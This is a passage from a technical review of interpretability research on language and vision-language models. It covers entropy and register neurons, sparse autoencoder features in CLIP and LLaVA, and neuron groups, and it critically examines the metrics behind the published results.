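To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights that barely affect any word's score directly. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were unlikely to have kept theirs without being useful. The researchers then ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the normalisation scale fixed. The second measurement gives the neuron's direct effect on the model's errors, so the share that passes through normalisation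 is:

share = 1 − direct effect ÷ total effect

If a neuron's total effect is 0.10 and its direct effect is 0.02, 80% of its effect is indirect. The total and direct effects hardly differed for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the total. Looking only at which words a neuron promotes would therefore miss most of what these entropy neurons do.

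One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is particularly active when text repeats. The researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the next word easy to predict. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Its activation fell when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repetition. So the neuron responds to repetition, but a list of the words that activate it most would probably look random, because any word can be part of a repeated passage.

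Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower every word's score according to how common the word is overall. One such neuron in Pythia, another text-only model, shifts probability from common words to rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the true frequencies of words, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common words too often.

The researchers found entropy neurons in several families of language models, including LLaMA2 7B, a relative of the language model in LLaVA, but they didn't test any vision-language models. They looked only at the last layer, and the neurons' effects varied between models, so we can't tell from this study how many neurons regulate confidence. The double ablation would also work on LLaVA, because its language model ends with the same kind of normalisation.

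### Internal bookkeeping

Some neurons in image encoders have an even less obvious function. Partway through many Vision Transformers, the vectors for a few patches, usually in plain areas such as an empty background, become far longer than the rest. These vectors lose information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. In DINOv2, a simple classifier identified the right ImageNet class 84.5% of the time from one of these long vectors, compared with 73.3% from the vector of a central patch.

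In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues interpreted the long vectors as a form of memory. They trained new models with a few extra vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The long patch vectors disappeared in all three kinds of model they tested, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in an existing OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. To show that these "register neurons" cause the long vectors, they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and set the neuron to zero at every other patch. A long vector appeared at the chosen patch, and by choosing several patches they could arrange the long vectors in a heart shape. Doing the same with random neurons had little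 effect.

The experiment also shows that the model needs the long vectors, but not in any particular place. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero, the model's performance on ImageNet dropped by about 20%, but accuracy stayed the same when they moved the activations to an extra vector outside the image.

They also applied the method to a version of LLaVA, using 100 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in its image encoder. LLaVA's average score on eight tests stayed at 46.2. The long vectors had drawn the language model's attention to irrelevant parts of the image, and moving the vectors made it easier to see which parts the model was using for its answer.

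Another experiment used the long vectors to defend CLIP against misleading text, such as a wrong label written on a photograph. Moving the long vectors onto the patches with text cut the share of successful attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, because those patches lost their own information. Painting over the text in the image worked about as well (7.6%).

A researcher who looked only at the patches that activate a register neuron might label it "plain background". That label could predict the neuron's activations fairly well but would miss what the neuron does. The useful test for such neurons is to move the activation without changing the image. If later layers used the activation as a sign that a patch was blank, moving it to a patch showing a dog should harm the model's answers differently than moving it outside the image.

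Jiang and colleagues mention two related discoveries by other teams. Some neurons signal that a feature is absent, and some very large activations in Vision Transformers act as constants that attention layers rely on, whatever the image shows. Neither would be easy to recognise from top-activating examples. Photographs without water, for instance, may have nothing visible in common.

### Redundant and dead neurons

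Some neurons may contribute little or nothing. Removing a dead neuron changes nothing because it is never active, and removing a redundant one may change little because other neurons carry the same information. Ablating one neuron at a time can't distinguish these cases, particularly when the rest of the network compensates for the missing neuron (self-repair).

Amjad and colleagues could tell them apart by ablating large groups. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much information they carry about the class, then asked how many were enough for normal performance and how many they had to remove before the network could no longer classify anything. In a network trained on small photographs, two layers gave very different answers:

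| Layer | Neurons in the layer | Enough for normal performance | Removed before classification fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 250 | About 70 | About 70 |
| Fourth | 500 | 100 | About 250 |

In the third layer, about 70 neurons were both sufficient and necessary, and the others appeared to be inactive. In the fourth layer, 100 neurons were sufficient, but the network kept some ability until the researchers had removed about 250. Many neurons in that layer must therefore have been able to replace one another.

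Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have removed more than 85% of the parameters of some networks with little loss of performance. A neuron can lose most of its weights and still work, so this doesn't mean that 85% of the neurons were useless. A neuron that seems dead may respond to something missing from the test images.

Xu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's "unknown" neurons may be redundant and poorly optimised. Removing 3.2% of the model's neurons lowered its score by 1.5 points, and removing 14.6% lowered it by 6.7, which is just under half a point for each 1% removed in both cases. If most of the unknown neurons were spare copies, we would expect the first removals to have almost no effect, and the score to fall faster once the copies were gone. The comparison is rough, because the first loss amounts to only 15 answers out of 1,000, but it gives no sign of a large reserve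 of neurons that LLaVA could lose without a drop in score.

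## Do combinations of neurons have clearer meanings than single neurons?

If a layer stores each concept as a direction across several neurons, as superposition predicts, neurons that make no sense individually may make sense in the right combination. The right combination is hard to find because even two neurons can be combined in infinitely many ways. The most common tool for finding such combinations is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions from a layer's activations without a predefined list of concepts.

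### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, converts it into a list of feature activations f, usually much longer than x, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction d of one feature. The original vector is therefore a sum of features, plus a constant b and an error ε:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

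Training adjusts the two matrices and b to minimise:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few features. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the K most active features. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of rebuilding vectors from a few features to neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s. Older methods searched for the best combination of features separately for each vector, which is too slow for modern language models.

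Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions for dog, piano and snow from the earlier example. The vector for a piano, (−0.5, 0.87), activates only the piano feature, at a strength of 1, although neither number means "piano" on its own. The vector for a dog and a piano together, (0.5, 0.87), activates both features at 0.5. The rebuilt vector is then (0.25, 0.43), half as long as the original, and the other half is error. The model uses the whole vector, so someone who studies only the features misses whatever the error contains.

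### Are features clearer than neurons in CLIP?

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured how similar the images that activate a unit are. For each pair of images, they took the similarity s according to another image model, and gave more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly:

MS = Σ(aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) ÷ Σ(aₙ × aₘ)

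Here aₙ and aₘ are the unit's activations on the two images, rescaled from 0 to 1. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but that couldn't produce the scores near 1 that the paper reports for units active on few images.) To check the score, the researchers showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score 79% of the time.

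These are the average scores for CLIP's final image vector, which has 768 coordinates:

| Model that judged similarity | Original coordinates | 768 features | 4 times as many features | 64 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| A smaller CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The features scored higher even when they didn't outnumber the coordinates. But the score probably exaggerates their advantage. The original coordinates all scored almost the same (0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002), which would be surprising if the score reflected what each one responds to.

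A likely reason is that these coordinates are active on every image. Suppose a coordinate has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten photographs of snow and 0.5 on 990 other photographs. The pairs of snow photographs carry less than 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of any two photographs. A feature active only on the same ten snow photographs would get a high score, even though its top images are the same as the coordinate's. The human comparisons provide some independent evidence for the features, because people saw only top images and some of the image sets came from original coordinates. But the paper doesn't report separate results for the comparisons that included those sets.

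The "neurons" in this comparison are also not neurons in this report's sense, because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The earlier test of DINOv3, which features passed far more often than neurons, is more convincing because it used ordinary convolutional channels and only pictures that activated each unit.

### Can features control CLIP better?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared how units affect CLIP's output. They raised one unit's activation to a high value at every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. A unit that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and a unit that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

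About 10–15% of units in the later layers scored above 0.1, for both features and original coordinates of the residual stream. In a sample of a quarter of each, however, features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for coordinates.

Features had an advantage because there were 64 times as many of them to choose from, not because they were individually better. The sample contained about 12,000 features and 192 coordinates, which works out to about 22 features for each word reached, compared with four coordinates. Having more units is still useful, because 768 coordinates could never provide a separate control for each of 5,000 words.

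Joseph and colleagues also used features to remove a misleading association. CLIP is worse at recognising a person's gender when hair colour points the wrong way, so they ablated the units that were more active on photographs of blond people. These are the best accuracies for the group CLIP found hardest:

| | Before ablation | Ablating coordinates | Ablating features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without harming overall accuracy | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
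| Allowing some loss on other groups | 77.8% | 80.6% | 86.7% |

The published percentages for this group all fit a total of 180 photographs, so the gain from features in the first row would be only six photographs. The features also had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried up to five autoencoders per layer and reported the best. The second row is stronger evidence, with a gain of about 16 photographs compared with five.

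### What happens in LLaVA?

Pach and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder between LLaVA's image encoder and its language model, then set one feature to a chosen value on every image patch. When they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature gradually turned the poem into one about pencils. Giving a "knife" feature a negative value made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description of a chopping board.

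They also steered 1,000 features on the white image, asked LLaVA for a one-word answer, and used CLIP to score how well the word matched each feature's top images. Steering raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between them. These features clearly affect LLaVA's answers, but the experiment doesn't show that they work better than neurons, because the researchers didn't steer neurons in the same way.

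Researchers can also look for meaning in the whole vector at one position. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) compared the vectors of visual tokens inside language models with the vectors of words from about three million captions. A word's vector depends on its sentence, so "stories" has a different vector in a caption about a tall building than in one about books. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words closest to each visual token fitted the image. Across 15 vision-language models, at least one word fitted for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 32% using the model's fixed vectors for isolated words.

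This may partly explain why Schwettmann's team found no meaning in the visual tokens entering GPT-J, because the team compared those tokens with isolated words. The 68% isn't comparable with a share of interpretable neurons, because a token's vector combines everything the model represents at one position in one image, while a neuron's label has to work across images. The test was also lenient, because a word could pass even if it described something elsewhere in the image.

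### Six image models compared

Even if features are clearer than neurons, people may not understand them well. Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand features in six Vision Transformers, after their control experiment showed that people could pass the usual forced-choice test by elimination. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model trained on images and captions), DINOv2 and DINOv3, all about the size of ViT-B.

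The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model, with 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others. They then took 559 varied ImageNet photographs and, for each one, picked the three features that contributed most to classifying it. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then did one of two tasks:

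- **Where is it?** Participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active.
- **What is it?** Participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

For the first task, the score depends on p, the share of the photograph where the feature is less active than at the clicked point. If m is the same share for a point of average activity, a click above that average scores:

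score = 50 + 50 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

For example, if m is 0.6 and p is 0.9, the score is 87.5. A click on a point of average activity scores 50, which is chance level, and a click on the most active point scores nearly 100.

For the second task, CLIP measured how well each description fitted the active parts of the feature's top photographs, with 0.19 as chance. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed their checks:

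| Model | Where: score | What: fit to photographs | What: agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

People understood the features of all six models better than chance, but CLIP and the other three newer models scored below ViT-B on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 scored lowest on two of the three tests, so people can overestimate how clear a feature is.

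The size of ViT-B's lead over CLIP is uncertain. It shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6 when the researchers rescored the same clicks using a different kind of heatmap, while the lead over SigLIP remained large. The researchers chose features for their role in ImageNet classification, which may also have favoured models trained on labelled photographs.

The study found no statistically significant correlation between how well people understood a model's features and how well the model classified images, divided them into labelled regions, or grouped parts of the same object. But with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach significance. All the correlations for the first two tasks were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the study doesn't rule out that more capable models have less understandable features.

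The concentration of a feature's activity within an image predicted scores better. Models whose features were active in small areas scored higher on all three measures, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. A small active area gives people something specific to look at, such as a wheel, but they have to guess what a feature means when it is active across a whole street.

DINOv2's features scored 0.71 in the main study, which didn't test neurons. In the earlier pilot, its neurons scored barely above chance (0.56). The features had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose them for their importance to the model's predictions.

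### What is wrong with features?

Researchers can get clearer features by allowing fewer to be active at once, but the error then grows. Pach and colleagues found this in CLIP's final image vector, with DINOv2 judging similarity:

| Features active per image | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 75% |

The clearest features therefore left more than two-thirds of the variance unexplained. In Joseph and colleagues' experiments, a patch in CLIP typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2. Even if every feature had a clear label, a list of 500 labels would be a poor explanation of one patch.

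The error can also affect how well features work in practice. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that amplifies CLIP's active features to improve its classifications. Amplifying them can make CLIP less accurate on images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, so the method turns off when the error is large.

Unlike neurons, which are fixed parts of the model, the features also depend on how researchers train the autoencoder. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random starting point and looked for matching features, using a fairly loose criterion. They found a match for 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. The models' scores hardly changed when the comparison included only features with a match, so the unmatched features weren't simply the confusing ones.

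Enlarging an autoencoder can split its features. For example, a "programming" feature may become separate features for Python and JavaScript. Either set could be reasonable, but the number of concepts found then depends on the size the researcher chose. Features can also absorb one another. An "animal" feature might stay inactive on dogs because a "dog" feature activates instead. The images that most strongly activate the "animal" feature would still show animals, so a researcher could easily miss that it doesn't respond to dogs.

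Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found another problem in more than 600 autoencoders trained on language models. Most evaluations weight every feature equally, although a few features account for much of the activity, so they grouped features by their average share of the total activation. They gave a language model each feature's description and asked it to rank three new texts by how strongly each activated the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

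The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that were active equally often. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because an average over all features gives little weight to the less clear ones that dominate the activity. However, features that account for a large share of the activation may not have a large effect on the output, and Zhang and Wang didn't study vision-language models.

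The dominant features also had more near-duplicates. In one autoencoder, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but the two features had similar output directions. Adding either direction made the same next word, "aim", more likely in most of the test prompts. A researcher might treat the two features as separate concepts even though the model uses them to do much the same thing.

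*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also examines the problem that features can score well even when a model's weights are random.

### Are neurons special?

Single neurons have some advantages over features. They are the model's own parts, so describing them all leaves no reconstruction error, and Arora's team found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of features. The nonlinear function also favors aligning concepts with neurons during training, which fits the impression Goh's team had that CLIP's neurons are easier to interpret than random directions.

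A proper test would show people the top images for CLIP neurons and for random directions without telling them which were which. The BERT study described earlier made a similar comparison for text and found no difference, but its units were not true neurons.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier with learned directions. To find these directions, they grouped images with similar activations and used the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each neuron and direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most. The directions scored higher than both the neurons and directions from a sparse autoencoder.

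The advantage held in a harder test with images that activated a unit less strongly. It was larger for similarity in colour than for similarity in object type. The score matched people's judgements well only in early layers, so the result may not apply to neurons for people or places. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, an older classifier, where the directions along which activations vary most gave clearer and more complete explanations than neurons did.

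Neither result contradicts the impression about CLIP, because neurons could be clearer than random directions and still less clear than directions chosen to fit the data. An earlier study by Colin's team, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), found that superposition affects some convolutional networks more than others, so comparing only their neurons can hide differences in how understandable the models are.

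### Groups of neurons that work together

Another approach builds features directly from neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded a layer's MLP activations in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text. They then approximated it as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Z gives each neuron's weight in each group, and Y gives each group's activity on each token. Suppose a group contains neuron 1 with a weight of 2 and neuron 2 with a weight of 1. If the group's activity on "Tuesday" is 3, it contributes 6 to neuron 1's activation and 3 to neuron 2's. The activities in Y can't be negative, so groups can't cancel each other through negative activity. The researchers also keep the groups small by setting all but the largest weights in Z to zero.

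The groups of neurons came from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. GPT-4o-mini described each group from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three-quarters of the groups responded more to the matching sentences than to the neutral ones, though this is an easy test to pass. The groups did about as well as features from large public autoencoders, and better than features from autoencoders of the same size trained on the same text. They were also better than the public autoencoders' features at steering the models' writing towards a concept.

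The groups help explain why a single neuron can look polysemantic. The groups for different days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. A shared neuron can identify Tuesday only in combination with the other neurons in Tuesday's group. When the researchers applied the method again to the groups, those for Python and JavaScript merged into a broader group for programming.

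The main comparisons were with other kinds of direction, so the results don't show how much clearer the groups are than single neurons. All three models were text-only, but the method needs only MLP activations, so it could be applied to LLaVA.

### Training a model to have clearer neurons

Researchers can also train a new model so that its neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), leogao describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the team then removed everything the model didn't need for that task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, and some were simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

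Setting more weights to zero made the circuits clearer but the models less capable. Larger models balanced the two better, but they are very expensive to train and run, and the team thinks it unlikely that anyone will build the most advanced models this way. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was also difficult, and the language part of LLaVA 1.5 has about 7 billion. The team has early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which would avoid replacing the ordinary models.
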